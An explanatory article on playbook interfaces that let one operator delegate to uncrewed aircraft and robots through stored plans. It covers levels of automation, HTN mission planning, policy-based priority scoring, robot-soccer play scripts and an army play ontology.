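# Playbook systems for delegating tasks to machines: stored plans that operators select, combine and modify

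## Why operators delegate to machines through stored plans

A playbook system lets one person direct one or more machines by choosing from a library of named plans, or plays, that people wrote in advance. Each play sets a goal and a range of acceptable methods. The operator calls a play, adds any requirements there is time to specify, and leaves the remaining choices to planning software. Christopher Miller, a human-factors researcher, and his colleagues began work on such systems in the late 1990s for uncrewed combat aircraft. They borrowed the name from team sports, where a captain can direct ten teammates with a couple of words.

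### One operator, several vehicles

People run machines in two broad ways. In manual control, a person continuously corrects the machine's motion. In supervisory control, a computer makes those corrections to hold an altitude or follow a route, while the operator gives it occasional commands and monitors the feedback. An airline pilot who dials a new heading into the autopilot is a supervisor in this sense. The engineer Mary Cummings made the same distinction at a workshop on drones, recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man Machine?* (2018). She said that flying an army drone counts as supervisory control once a computer mediates the task somewhere in the process.

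Manual control does not work for several vehicles at once. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) reported in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* that each drone then flying over Afghanistan took four to five controllers, all fully busy with low-level control of the aircraft or its sensors, much of it by joystick. The drones generally flew alone. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wanted to reverse the ratio, and funded a program to show one person controlling five or more combat drones in a realistic simulation. That requires at least a twentyfold cut in people per aircraft, which better joysticks will not achieve because the limit is the operator's attention. Someone steering by hand has to watch how the vehicle responds to each correction, and cannot watch a second vehicle in the meantime. The operator may also have another job,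 such as flying a crewed aircraft with the drones as wingmen.

### Levels of automation

Some of the work therefore has to pass to the computer, and researchers have usually described how much as a "level of automation". The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978. It has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything, at level 7 the computer acts and then reports what it did, and at level 10 it acts without having to ask or report. In 2000 Sheridan, the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens refined the scale by splitting a job into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) give the example of the American THAAD missile-defense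 system, which has fairly high automation in the first three stages and low automation in the last, so a human keeps control over execution.

More automation can help people make decisions, but it can also lead them astray when it is wrong. Parasuraman and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and others in which participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and pick a friendly unit to engage it. Some got an aid that listed possible pairings with facts such as distances. Others got advice as a ranking of every option, the top three, or a single best choice. The advice was right either 80 or 60 percent of the time. Good advice made decisions faster and more accurate, and the single best choice helped most. When the advice was bad, accuracy fell drastically in all three forms, while people with the plain list had no such drop. The drop was also larger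 with the 80 percent aid than with the 60 percent one, presumably because people had less reason to check it. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that designers can automate information-gathering heavily but should keep automated decision-making moderate where lives are at stake. Delegation is somewhat at odds with that advice, since its purpose is to let the machine make some decisions.

Another objection to traditional designs is that they do not adapt as a mission changes. According to *What to Automate* (2013), their designers choose the type and level of automation, which then stay fixed. An operator may have an hour of quiet transit followed by a three-minute attack, and a level that suits the transit will overload the operator during the attack. A level high enough for the attack leaves little to do for the rest of the flight, which risks over-reliance, fading skills and a weaker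 grasp of the situation, all familiar problems of static automation. Automation also does not reliably reduce workload. Parasuraman and Miller (2006), in *Delegation Interfaces for Human Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, warned that it can increase both workload and training needs, and that combined with poor interfaces and unlucky events it can lead to accidents.

Some researchers would drop levels-of-automation scales altogether. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the scales predict human performance well enough to guide the design of complex workplaces. But van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, still propose levels of automation as part of a shared language for designers, alongside reusable patterns for dividing work between people and machines.

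In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (2005), Miller redefines "level" using three dimensions of a subordinate's autonomy: abstraction, authority and aggregation. An assistant who can act on "Get me to LAX on Monday" handles a more abstract task, and so has more autonomy, than one who must be told which booking site to use and whether to reserve a car. The assistant has more authority if the boss does not have to approve each booking. Aggregation refers to the resources the assistant controls, so it is higher with a $5,000 spending limit than with a $100 one.

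Miller divides authority alone into seven grades, from full (carry out the task and report nothing) through approval (submit a plan and wait) down to none. The grade can vary within a mission, so a drone may have no single level of automation even during one flight. For a task called "Overfly target", in which a drone flies past a place and photographs it, the operator might demand approval of the choice of aircraft, give the software full authority over the route, and accept only recommendations about the photograph. Miller admitted that his own software had mostly worked with only one grade, in which it made any plan it could within the operator's constraints and submitted it for approval before or during execution.

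### Who changes the level

If no fixed setting works throughout a mission, the setting has to change during it. In adaptable automation, the operator changes it, as a pilot does by switching an autopilot on or off. In adaptive automation, the software changes it in response to a mission event, a drop in the operator's performance, a computer model of the operator's state, or a physiological signal such as brain activity.

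One argument for adaptive automation is that operators may ask for help too late or not at all. People tend to be overconfident and inaccurate about their own performance and workload, according to *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022). Another argument is that asking for help adds work, and operators have the least time for it when they most need help. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) reports the complaint that adaptable systems require operators to make decisions about autonomy on top of doing the job itself.

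With adaptive automation, by contrast, the machine decides who is in charge, which *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* treats as the approach's main drawback. Critics have complained since at least 1994 that a system which changes its own behavior is harder to predict. But *Teaming with Technology*, a review of studies, finds that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and brings moderate gains in performance and safety. Badly timed or opaque switching can erode trust, however, and adaptive automation works best when users can see each change and quickly override it, which gives much of the authority back to the operator.

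The adaptive and adaptable camps overlap. Parasuraman, who helped develop the playbook idea, also ran experiments on simulated reconnaissance missions and interpreted the results as support for adaptive automation. A hybrid is also possible, in which the software steps in only when time is very short. But playbooks belong on the adaptable side, and the debate continues. *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (Calhoun, 2022) placed that side at the "forefront of human-automation teaming". Playbooks assume that designers can make delegating so quick and easy that even a busy operator can do it.

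### What delegation requires

Miller and his colleagues modeled delegation to machines on delegation between people. Managers and commanders have always had to get work done through others they could not watch, and Miller saw no reason to invent a new relationship for machines. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* sets out six requirements for this relationship.

The supervisor keeps overall responsibility for the outcome and the authority that goes with it, and can vary the detail of instructions from exact steps to loose guidelines. The subordinate must know the work well and be able to do it, because the supervisor has to handle any gaps in its competence. The supervisor therefore needs to know where those gaps are, and either avoid assigning tasks that depend on the missing skills or, when in doubt, give closer instructions and oversight.

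Delegation also needs a language that is easy to use, whether there is an hour to brief or five seconds, and that lets the supervisor refer directly to tasks, goals and constraints. Most importantly, both sides must understand it in the same way. For this purpose, Miller's playbooks use a shared task model, a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks that the operator and the planning software both work from. Miller thought a full delegation language should cover goals, plans, things to avoid, things to include and general priorities, but his early playbook prototypes handled only plans and things to include. Finally, delegating gives the subordinate limited authority to act, which can come with conditions such as checking back before using a particular resource. The broader this authority is, the more work the supervisor saves.

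An earlier version of the list, which Miller and colleagues published in 2002 under the heading "informed delegation", began with the subordinate's knowledge and had no separate entry for the supervisor's responsibility. The later list puts that responsibility first, though it is the requirement engineering can do least to meet. A designer can build in an override and knowledge of the domain, but whether an operator understands enough of what the machines are doing to take responsibility for it depends on the person and the day as well as the interface.

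### Workload, unpredictability and competence

Miller states bluntly that delegation saves effort only if the operator gives some decisions to the machine. The operator may not foresee what the machine will then decide. In a 2007 paper, Miller and Parasuraman weigh workload and unpredictability against the competence of the human-machine system, which is its ability to do the right thing across the situations it meets. Workload is the effort the operator spends to get that behavior, and unpredictability is the operator's uncertainty about what the machine will do.

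For any given design, they argue, a certain level of competence requires some mix of workload and unpredictability. An operator who plans a drone's route knows exactly where it will go but has less time for everything else, while leaving the route to the software saves that time but may produce a surprising route. Making the system handle more kinds of situation increases workload or unpredictability. A better design can reduce both, for example by offering a quicker way to give instructions or a clearer display of the machine's plan. On this view, adaptive automation accepts unpredictability to save work, and adaptable automation does the reverse. The scheme explains why "reduce workload" is an incomplete goal, but it has no units, so designers cannot use it to work out how much surprise an hour of saved effort is worth.

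A play makes delegation easier partly by moving work to before the mission, when people have time to settle the goal and the acceptable methods. The operator can later invoke all of it with a short label. The machine is also less likely to surprise the operator, because both start from the same definition of the play. Someone still has to write the plays, and the benefit depends on whether the writers foresaw roughly the right situations.

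### The Hail Mary pass

In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller (2014) uses a play from American football to explain what a plan's name conveys. In a Hail Mary pass, many players run far downfield and the quarterback, who directs the attack, throws the ball to one of them in the hope of gaining a lot of ground at once. The name specifies the goal and the general method, but leaves open how many players run, which paths they take, when the quarterback throws and to whom, and how everyone dodges and blocks. A Hail Mary can be played in endlessly many ways, and anyone who knows the game would recognize nearly all of them.

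The limits a play sets matter as much as the freedom it gives players. Running with the ball may gain as much ground, but it is not a Hail Mary, and a player who did it unprompted would be departing from the play. A called play therefore specifies more than a goal, which would allow any method, but much less than a script. It also depends on rules that nobody states when calling it, which Miller calls the "backplane".

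After choosing a play, the quarterback can narrow it by telling four players which patterns to run, or turn it into something new by lining up for a Hail Mary, faking the throw and running. Calling the play by name takes a moment, and each added instruction takes longer. Going over the plan with the team takes longest, but afterwards the quarterback knows much better what the others will do, and the plan itself may improve. The operator can therefore choose a different balance between effort and unpredictability for each call, whereas the designers of a system with one fixed level would have set that balance in advance. The quarterback also does all this while playing, much like a pilot with drone wingmen.

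### From tasking interfaces to Playbook

In 1999, Miller, Pelican and Goldman presented the idea as "tasking interfaces" for uncrewed combat aircraft at a conference on intelligent user interfaces. Prototypes for teams of combat aircraft and for small tactical robots followed in 2000, and Honeywell Laboratories was a partner in the aircraft work. By 2002, Miller and Harry Funk were at Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT), the Minneapolis company that later developed the system under the trademark Playbook. Parasuraman, at George Mason University in Virginia, used methods from experimental psychology to test the idea with Miller and others in a robot game called RoboFlag. In 2007, Miller and Parasuraman published the fullest statement of the theory, "Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation", in the journal *Human Factors*.

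## The first prototype: planning a mission for uncrewed combat aircraft

Miller's group worked with Honeywell Laboratories to build a playbook for planning missions on the ground before takeoff. A mission leader used it to plan for a team of uncrewed F-16 fighters in a simulation. Miller and colleagues began with ground planning because it demands less of the user, the simulation and the interface designer than directing aircraft in flight does. Robert Goldman and Michael Pelican designed and built the published example, and a Honeywell Initiatives Grant paid for it.

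### From the screen to the aircraft

The system has five components. The operator uses an interface that displays the available tasks and the plan so far. A planner, the Mission Analysis Component, checks the operator's partial plan and can complete it. The interface and the planner communicate entirely in the terms of the shared task model. During flight, an event handler adjusts the finished plan from moment to moment, and control algorithms turn the handler's output into movements of the aircraft and its sensors.

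Instructions become more concrete as they pass down this chain. The operator might ask for an attack on an airfield. The planner turns the request into a sequence of tasks for particular aircraft, using specialist tools such as a route planner where necessary. The event handler works through that sequence, adjusting it slightly as conditions change, and the control algorithms fly the aircraft. The operator receives feedback in terms of the same tasks.

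In their diagram of the system, Miller and colleagues label the planner's output "provably correct plans" and the event handler's "provably safe reactions". These proofs depend on what the designers have put into the model. The planner will stay within every fuel limit and deadline it has on record, but if nobody has entered a new missile battery near the target, a plan can pass every check and still lead the aircraft past that battery.

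### The shared task model

The shared task model describes what the machines can do, because the operator will use it to command them, whereas task analysis in human-factors research usually describes what a person does. The planning software was meant to take part in a briefing much as a pilot does. A pilot who hears "ground attack" already has a good idea of what the mission will involve, which details the commander still has to supply, and which decisions pilots will make for themselves.

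Formally, a task in the hierarchy is either primitive or breaks down into subtasks. Some subtasks have to come before others, while the order of the rest may be free. Some are optional. Others are alternatives, of which the plan needs one. A simplified model in the 2002 paper includes these breakdowns:

- **Perform Mission:** one of Combat Air Patrol, Air Attack or Ground Attack.
- **Ground Attack:** Ingress (flying in), Target Attack and Egress (flying out), with Defense Suppression as an option.
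- **Ingress:** Take Off, then optionally Assemble, then Fly to Objective.
- **Defense Suppression:** one of Artillery Support, Decoy or Auxiliary Attack.

Even this small model allows many versions of a ground attack, just as football teams can run a Hail Mary in many ways. The plan can omit defense suppression or use one of three methods for it, and the aircraft can assemble after takeoff or not, which makes eight combinations. Routes, altitudes and choices of aircraft multiply the number further.

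The designers have to decide how far down the hierarchy goes, and Miller and colleagues distinguish two stopping levels. A *human primitive task* is the lowest level at which an operator can or would want to give orders. An *automation primitive task* is the lowest level at which the software needs to reason, usually because existing control software can execute the task directly. The operator may need to set an exact speed in one application, while "Move to Position" is detailed enough in another. In both, the automation still has to control the flaps, trim tabs and fuel injectors. The human level is normally higher than the automation level, although the two can coincide. If an event handler makes the low-level choices in flight, the planner can stop earlier, at whatever level of detail the handler accepts.

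Before a mission, the model is completely general. The operator and the planner make it specific by choosing among tasks and filling in parameters, such as the location of the objective. Almost every task's parameters include a start and end time, which are particularly hard to set in advance.

Operators work with partial plans because specifying every detail of a mission in advance is impractical. A fully specified plan might call for a flap setting of 3.17 degrees at 27.16 seconds past 13:42, but the need for that setting becomes clear only a fraction of a second beforehand. According to Miller and colleagues, the only practical examples of fully specified missions are records of missions already flown. A partial plan becomes executable once it contains enough detail for the software to do the rest.

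How much detail a person must supply depends partly on the software. If the route planner cannot work without waypoints, someone has to supply them. Designers can also require more than the software needs. Miller and colleagues often required a person to supply certain details, including the target, even where a planner might have been able to choose them.

### How the planner completes a plan

The Mission Analysis Component is a hierarchical task network (HTN) planner. It starts with the task the operator has chosen, picks a stored method for doing it, and replaces the task with that method's subtasks. It repeats this for each subtask until only tasks that the event handler can take over remain. If one method leads to a dead end, the planner can try another.

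An HTN planner combines methods that people have already written down. Many other AI planners search for any sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal, and may find one that no person has thought of. An HTN planner is less likely to produce such a novel plan, but the operator is more likely to recognize its plans because the operator and the planner use the same hierarchy.

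Designers of newer systems have chosen HTN planning for similar reasons. *Hierarchical Plan Execution for Cooperative UxV Missions* describes ICTUS, a system that coordinates uncrewed vehicles using mission templates based on military doctrine. A person must give final approval to a military decision, and that approval means little unless the person understands what the plan will lead to, so the plan must be in high-level, readable terms. Computation is another reason, since a planner cannot feasibly plan a long mission in full beforehand without contextual information to help it choose among tasks.

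The Honeywell planner also used constraint propagation, in which each choice limits the remaining options. Suppose an aircraft can fly 600 kilometers on its fuel, and the operator picks a target 250 kilometers from base. The direct round trip is 500 kilometers, which leaves 100 for detours. The aircraft can no longer make a decoy run that adds 120 kilometers, so the interface can gray out that option.

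The planner checks choices as the operator makes them, so the operator learns that a combination is impossible before putting more effort into it. This encourages operators to enter the most important details first, since later choices have to fit around them. A careless early choice can remove a good option from the menu, but the operator can restore it by retracting the choice.

### The airfield-denial mission

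The upper half of the prototype's screen shows the plan as the operator builds it. The lower half has a list of available aircraft, a space for the aircraft and weapons already in use, and a terrain map. A button brings up a timeline of what each aircraft will do. Miller and colleagues found that the task hierarchy alone showed sequence and causes well but was poor at showing which aircraft did what, for how long, and where.

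At startup the screen shows three plays: interdiction, airfield denial, and suppression of enemy air defenses. A mission leader who wants to stop an enemy from using an airfield clicks "Airfield Denial" to open a menu, then either tells the planner to plan the whole task or fills in some of it by hand. The menu also lists only those optional subtasks that are currently feasible. The stored play has phases for ingress, attack and egress, and allows for suppressing air defenses before or during the attack.

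The leader must supply four more items: a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The leader selects each one from the menu and then clicks on the map. Because the menu choice comes first, the system records the location's role in the mission along with its coordinates.

The leader could now leave the rest to the planner. With more time, or less trust in the planner, the leader might open the ingress subtask instead, which starts as a blank template with no default way of flying in. The aircraft can travel in formation or dispersed. Either way, they take off and then fly one or more legs to given locations. The leader might select formation flight, limit the altitude on takeoff, and add a waypoint that keeps the aircraft behind a ridge. The leader can also pick particular aircraft from the list or let the planner choose.

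Pressing "Finish Plan" passes the partial plan to the Mission Analysis Component, which fills the remaining gaps and can choose among possible completions by their resource use. The interface then displays the planner's decisions, and the leader can accept them or withdraw an earlier choice. If no plan fits, for example because the target is farther away than the fuel allows, the planner reports the problem instead of dropping one of the leader's requirements. This matters because a leader in a hurry might not notice that a waypoint had disappeared.

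The leader could get a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, presumably the play and its four required points. Miller thought better planning software could reduce the number further. But this count leaves out much of the work, such as deciding where to put the staging point and checking the finished plan.

Users could not yet add their own top-level plays. The design allowed them to build plays from existing ones or from scratch, but the team had not implemented either option, so a leader whose mission matched none of the three plays needed a programmer to add one. Other groups have written plays in quite different notations, from robot-soccer scripts to an army ontology.

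### Five kinds of instruction

The leader in this example gave two kinds of instructions: a plan to follow and requirements that the plan had to meet. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* lists five kinds, each of which gives the subordinate a different duty. A leader can combine them in a single order.

| Instruction | Example | The subordinate's duty | Progress by 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Put this airfield out of use | Achieve the goal by any available means, or report that this is impossible | Possible in principle |
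| Plan | Fly an airfield-denial mission | Follow the plan if possible, whatever the outcome, or report that this is impossible | Working in prototypes |
| Negative constraint | Do not fly through this valley | Avoid the action or state if possible, or report otherwise | Possible in principle |
| Stipulation | Use this staging point | Perform the action or reach the state if possible, or report otherwise | Working in prototypes |
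| Policy | Put this unit's requests ahead of routine ones | Get the best result according to the stated priorities | Working in separate systems |

A goal and a plan require different things of a subordinate, though they can sound almost the same in a briefing. A subordinate given the goal of closing an airfield has to look for some way to close it, while one given a plan has met its obligation once it flies the mission, even if the runway survives.

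The prototype represented goals only implicitly, within its tasks. To accept a goal as an instruction, it would have needed a model that represents goals and plans separately, such as the plan-goal graphs that Sewell and Geddes described in 1990. Miller considered this a slight modification, though the interface and the planner would also have had to change.

Negative constraints needed less work. Operators had to be able to enter them on the screen, and the planner had to avoid whatever they ruled out. The 2002 paper had already listed the ability to prohibit tasks or resources as a requirement for a playbook interface, so the designers saw the need before they had the software. Without negative constraints, an operator who wants to keep aircraft out of a valley has to specify a route around it, which leaves the planner far fewer choices than a ban would.

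### Scoring options with a policy

Commanders sometimes cannot name a goal or a plan in advance because their orders have to cover a wide range of unpredictable situations. The most they can do then is say which outcomes matter more than others. Miller calls a set of such statements a policy. His group built policy systems to divide bandwidth on a battlefield communications network and to help airline dispatchers during disruptions.

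In the battlefield system, each policy statement gives an importance score to a type of request. The statement can specify who owns the request, where the information comes from, where it is going and what it contains. One of Miller's example statements gives requests for weather information a score of 0.2. Another gives them 0.8 if they belong to the zone reconnaissance task and concern data going from a particular satellite to a particular cavalry division. When statements overlap, the system checks them in a set order, typically from the most specific to the most general, and uses the first one that matches.

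Suppose two weather requests arrive at once. Request A fits the specific statement and scores 0.8, while request B fits only the general one and scores 0.2. The system can also give partial credit when it meets a request imperfectly, for instance with older or less detailed data. The network might have room for either of these options:

- Deliver A in full and drop B, for a score of 0.8.
- Deliver B in full and A at half the requested quality. If half the quality earns half the points, this scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

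The controller would choose the first option. If the commander had put the general statement at the top of the list, both requests would have scored 0.2. Delivering A alone would then earn 0.2 and the second option 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the controller would have chosen the second. A commander can therefore get the priorities wrong just by putting sensible statements in the wrong order.

Most commanders also have superiors with priorities of their own. The system compares a request with each commander's policy in turn, moving up the chain of command, and each commander can decide how to combine the scores. In Miller's illustration, a request scores 0.9 under the lowest commander's policy. It scores 0.5 under the next commander's policy, and that commander has specified that this score should replace the first. It scores 0.7 under the top commander's policy, and that commander takes the average,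 so the final score is (0.5 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.6. Commanders can also set a ceiling or a floor, or use a weighted average.

The airline system had no single chain of command to follow. It represented the competing interests of crew scheduling, maintenance, marketing, passengers and finance, and gave each a relative weight.

Miller had not yet combined policies and plays in one system, but he thought the way to do it was clear, because specific orders already imply priorities. A commander who calls an airfield-denial mission the most important task of the day is in effect giving priority to its needs for aircraft, munitions, fuel and bandwidth. Specific orders will usually get a commander closer to the desired result, so a play could settle most of the mission, and Miller wanted to keep policies mainly for situations the play's writers had not foreseen.

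### Directing aircraft already in flight

The first prototype planned each mission from the ground, so every ingress included a takeoff. By 2004 SIFT was working on mixed teams of aircraft, as *A Playbook Approach to Variable Autonomy Control* (Funk, Goldman and colleagues, 2004) describes. DARPA funded the new interface through a small-business research grant. It was meant for operators to use in real time, when they might be busy with other critical tasks.

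The 2002 paper had already sketched how a pilot might tell an uncrewed wingman to "Reconnoiter" and name an area, leaving the aircraft to choose its own path and speed. How much detail people want to control also depends on their rank. Miller and colleagues expected a lieutenant colonel with many aircraft to give only high-level orders, while a captain would probably want to review even the smallest steps of a plan.

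Once aircraft are in flight, the planner must account for what they are already doing. If an operator assigns an airfield-denial mission to a drone in a holding pattern, the stored ingress task still begins with a takeoff. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller describes this as a current challenge and says the system should either remove the takeoff or show it as complete.

The "Overfly target" play, which Miller used in 2005 to explain levels of automation, offers one way to do this. The planner can accomplish its first subtask, "Achieve Airborne", by finding an aircraft and having it take off or by requisitioning one that is already flying. An HTN planner can handle different starting positions without a separate play for each if the designers write the alternative methods and the planner has up-to-date information about the aircraft.

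The aircraft then flies to the target through a series of waypoints. An operator can call "Overfly target" and let the planner, by then renamed the Planning and Analysis Component, work out the lower-level steps. In principle the operator can also order "Achieve Airborne" and then "Fly to Target", or send the aircraft to one waypoint at a time. Sending it to individual waypoints is close to the usual way of directing a single drone, so an operator who loses confidence in the planner can take over more of the work without leaving the playbook.

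A plan that was feasible at takeoff may stop being feasible an hour later because of headwinds, equipment failures or enemy countermeasures. Miller therefore wanted the planner to keep monitoring the mission and report when the plan was no longer likely to accomplish the operator's task. In 2005 this was still only a requirement for a real-time system.

Miller warned that an operator who changes the plan in flight by overriding the automation may act too late or make the system unstable. Some aircraft may not allow overrides for certain tasks, such as individual flight-control commands.

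SIFT's early playbooks let the software use any equipment it had access to, within the operator's constraints. But a company of soldiers may want the software to use the company's drone freely and to get permission before using the battalion's. Miller proposed adding explicit permissions for each resource.

The operator also has to keep track of all this. In *Providing Appropriate Situation Awareness within a Mixed-Initiative Control System*, Whitlow, Dorneich and colleagues (2002) feared that directing uncrewed teams could easily meet three conditions that Sarter and Woods had linked to trouble with automation: the automation has a lot of authority and autonomy, its users poorly understand how it works, and they cannot easily see what it is doing. They also cited earlier research in which most of the workload in multitasking came from building and updating a picture of the situation. If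 the same is true of drone operators, calling a play in a few seconds reduces only the smaller part of their workload.

These prototypes left open whether playbooks helped operators. In 2002 Miller and colleagues expected better performance and awareness based on earlier research, but they had no simulation rich enough to test the idea with people. In 2005 Miller still described the work as a proof of concept, and acknowledged that delegating to a poorly trained or badly matched subordinate can create more work than it saves. Miller and Parasuraman's 2007 article, *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, presents a prototype for planning drone missions with a scenario of its use, and suggests that delegation can improve performance while keeping workload manageable. A scenario can show that the software produces a plan, but finding out whether operators plan faster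 or better with it requires a trial with them.

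## Writing a play down: robot-soccer scripts and an army ontology

A leader who needed a fourth play in the Honeywell prototype had to ask a programmer for it. CMDragons, Carnegie Mellon University's robot-soccer team, needed a quicker method because its members often changed their plays between matches. They wrote each play as a short text file in a language that *Plays as Effective Multiagent Plans* (Bowling, Browning and Veloso, 2004) describes. Once a match starts, software rather than an operator picks a play, assigns the robots to it and decides when to stop it, so the file or the code that runs it must already include anything an operator might have added at the last moment.

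### A play as a script

CMDragons competed in RoboCup's small-size league, where teams of five robots play with a golf ball on a field 2.8 meters long. Overhead cameras feed a computer beside the field, which sends commands to the whole team 30 times a second. The ball travels at more than four meters per second and can cross the field in under a second, so a person has no time to choose the next move.

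*STP* (Browning, Bruce and colleagues, 2005) divides the control software into three layers called skills, tactics and plays. Skills are low-level actions, a tactic selects skills for one robot, and a play coordinates the team. One tactic makes a robot search a region for the best spot from which to deflect a pass into the goal. Someone writing a play only has to name that tactic and give the region, without working out how the robot will get there.

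The main keywords in a play file are:

- `APPLICABLE`: conditions that must all hold before the software may choose the play. A second `APPLICABLE` line gives an alternative set.
- `DONE`: conditions that end the play, with a result of succeeded, completed, aborted or failed.
- `TIMEOUT`: how long the play may run before the software aborts it.
- `ROLE`: a list of tactics for one robot to perform in order. Each play has four roles, since the goalkeeper is separate.
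- `OROLE`: a way to pick out an opponent, such as the one closest to the ball, so that a tactic can refer to it.

A play called "Two Attackers, Pass from Corner" applies only when the team is on offense and the ball is in one of the opponents' corners. Role 1 passes to role 3 and then marks the opponent nearest the ball. Role 3 moves into position, receives the pass and shoots, while the other two robots block and defend. When the robot handling the ball finishes a tactic, each robot moves on to the next tactic on its list, if it has one, so the receiver prepares for the ball just as the passer starts marking. The play ends when the team is no longer on offense or after 15 seconds.

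In classical planning, each action has stated effects, which a planner uses to chain actions together. The soccer plays have no stated effects, because the play writers could not predict what an unknown opponent would do. They instead specified when to abandon a play. The software therefore cannot check in advance that a play will work, whereas the HTN planner in the first prototype could check a mission against its fuel limits.

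The software fills the roles in the order they appear in the file. Role 1, which usually handles the ball, gets the most suitable of the four robots, role 2 gets the most suitable of the remaining three, and so on. The software keeps reviewing these assignments during the play and swaps robots if another is now better placed. It strongly favors the current assignment, to keep robots from repeatedly switching roles. Whatever its role, a robot will also depart from the play to take a quick shot with a high chance of success. The soccer team's designers deliberately allowed this kind of improvisation, which would count as breaking the play if a football player did it during a Hail Mary.

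### Learning which play to choose

Every play has a weight, initially 1. When the team needs a new play, the software picks at random among those that apply, with chances proportional to their weights:

```
chance of play i = weight of i / total weight of all applicable plays
```

After the play ends, the software updates the weight of the play it ran:

```
new weight = old weight × m^(1 / chance of play i)
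```

The multiplier *m* is 3/2 for a success, 2/3 for a failure, 11/10 for a completed play and 10/11 for an aborted one. The software then rescales the weights of all the applicable plays so that their total stays the same. Plays that did not apply keep their weights.

Bowling and colleagues give an example with three plays: Offense 1, Offense 2 and Corner. Each has a weight of 1. The ball is not in a corner, so only the two offense plays apply, and each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. The software picks Offense 2, and the team scores. The play's weight rises to 1.5² = 2.25. The software then rescales the two offense weights so that they total 2 again, which gives Offense 1 a weight of 0.62 and Offense 2 a weight of 1.38. If all three plays apply next time, their chances are 21, 46 and 33 percent. Corner would also have had a 33 percent chance before the goal, so a specialized play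 does not become less likely to be chosen because it did not apply earlier.

The software only gets a result for the play it chose, not for the alternatives. A play it seldom chooses therefore produces few results, so the exponent makes each one count for more. The method adapts Exp3, an algorithm from research on gamblers choosing among slot machines with unknown payoffs. Over a long enough run, algorithms of this kind do about as well on average as if they had used the best option from the start.

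A soccer match is short, however, so the team chose multipliers large enough to have an effect within one game. As a result, the weights can change sharply after a single goal. Suppose two plays apply, with weights of 0.2 and 1.8, and the software chooses the first, which had a 10 percent chance of selection. If the play leads to a goal, the software multiplies its weight by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. After rescaling, the play's chance of selection is about 86 percent.

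Something similar happened at RoboCup 2003, when CMDragons beat Toin Albatross 10–0. An aggressive play with two attackers led to three goals, and the software soon chose it most often. Toward the end of the half, a more cautious play that had rarely been chosen scored once, and it became the main play for the rest of the game. Bowling and colleagues could not tell whether the opponents had changed their tactics, perhaps during a timeout around then, or whether the cautious play had just been unlucky earlier. They thought it was the better play anyway, because the aggressive one relied on deflections that could send the ball out of bounds. Because CMDragons won so easily, the match is a poor test of whether the choice of play mattered.

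The team's earlier simulations are better evidence. The team ran four attacking plays against three simple defenses, and the best attack depended on the defense. A simpler updating rule improved the team's performance within a single game, but it sometimes got stuck, so the team replaced it. The team also reached the RoboCup quarterfinals in 2002 and semifinals in 2003, and won the 2003 American Open. Those results show that a team using plays could compete, but good passing and fast robots would have helped any strategy.

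### The army's vocabulary

Soldiers and different types of aircraft need a shared definition of a play before they can share plays. *Ontology of Plays for Autonomous Teaming and Collaboration* (Kasmier, Merrell and colleagues, 2021) proposes a common vocabulary for the US Army's drones. This vocabulary is an ontology, a set of precisely defined terms arranged from general to specific, which lets different computer systems label their data in the same way. The University at Buffalo, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Army's aviation acquisition office developed the ontology, called OPTaC.

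In OPTaC, a *plan* is a set of instructions for acts through which someone expects to achieve an objective. The *objective* is the part of the plan that prescribes the goal. A *play* is a plan that also prescribes a pattern of acts intended to achieve the goal reliably, specifies roles that participants fulfill by performing those acts, and is meant for "some competitive context".

An *action regulation* makes an act required, permitted or prohibited. A team member's role consists of the regulations that apply to that member. In a search-and-rescue play, for instance, the aircraft relaying communications must keep the team in contact with its base, and would probably have the right to change its altitude and radio frequency to do so. Regulations come from someone with an *authority role*, the power to create, change or remove them. The soccer language has no equivalent. Its robots have tactics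 to perform, and any freedom they have is in the tactics' code, whereas an OPTaC play can state a machine's discretion where a commander can read it.

OPTaC also helps match aircraft to roles. The search-and-rescue team needs one member that can relay communications, one with sensors for searching and one that can grab and lift equipment. Software can trace the play to the acts it prescribes, then to the capabilities those acts need, and then to the aircraft that have them. If no aircraft on the team can lift equipment, a query would show this, and the team could request another member or look for a different play. This depends on somebody keeping the records of each aircraft's equipment up to date.

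In the army ontology, plays can contain other plays. A planner sending the rescue team into enemy territory might include a formation play to protect it on the way in. A soccer play lists only tactics, so an author who wants to reuse part of one has to copy that part.

Kasmier and colleagues report no trial with aircraft or soldiers. OPTaC cannot fly a mission by itself, so a separate planner and control system would have to carry out the instructions.

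### Does a play need an opponent?

The "competitive context" condition is supposed to distinguish plays from other reusable plans, such as recipes and routes. It suits football but fits search and rescue badly. The three-member team that finds and retrieves equipment would work the same way without an enemy. Kasmier and colleagues set one version of this example in a hostile region, but they also recommend OPTaC for disaster relief and emergency services, where the problem is usually a flood or a fire. Under their formal definition, only agents with goals of their own can compete, so floods and fires can't count as competitors.

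A looser reading of the condition would include rescue teams, but it would also make the condition too broad to serve its purpose. On this reading, two agents are competitors if one's success makes the other's less likely, more difficult or less valuable, and the play's goal only has to influence some contest between them. Two rescue teams that both need the last available helicopter would qualify, but so would two restaurants, and a recipe that divides the work between two cooks could then be a play.

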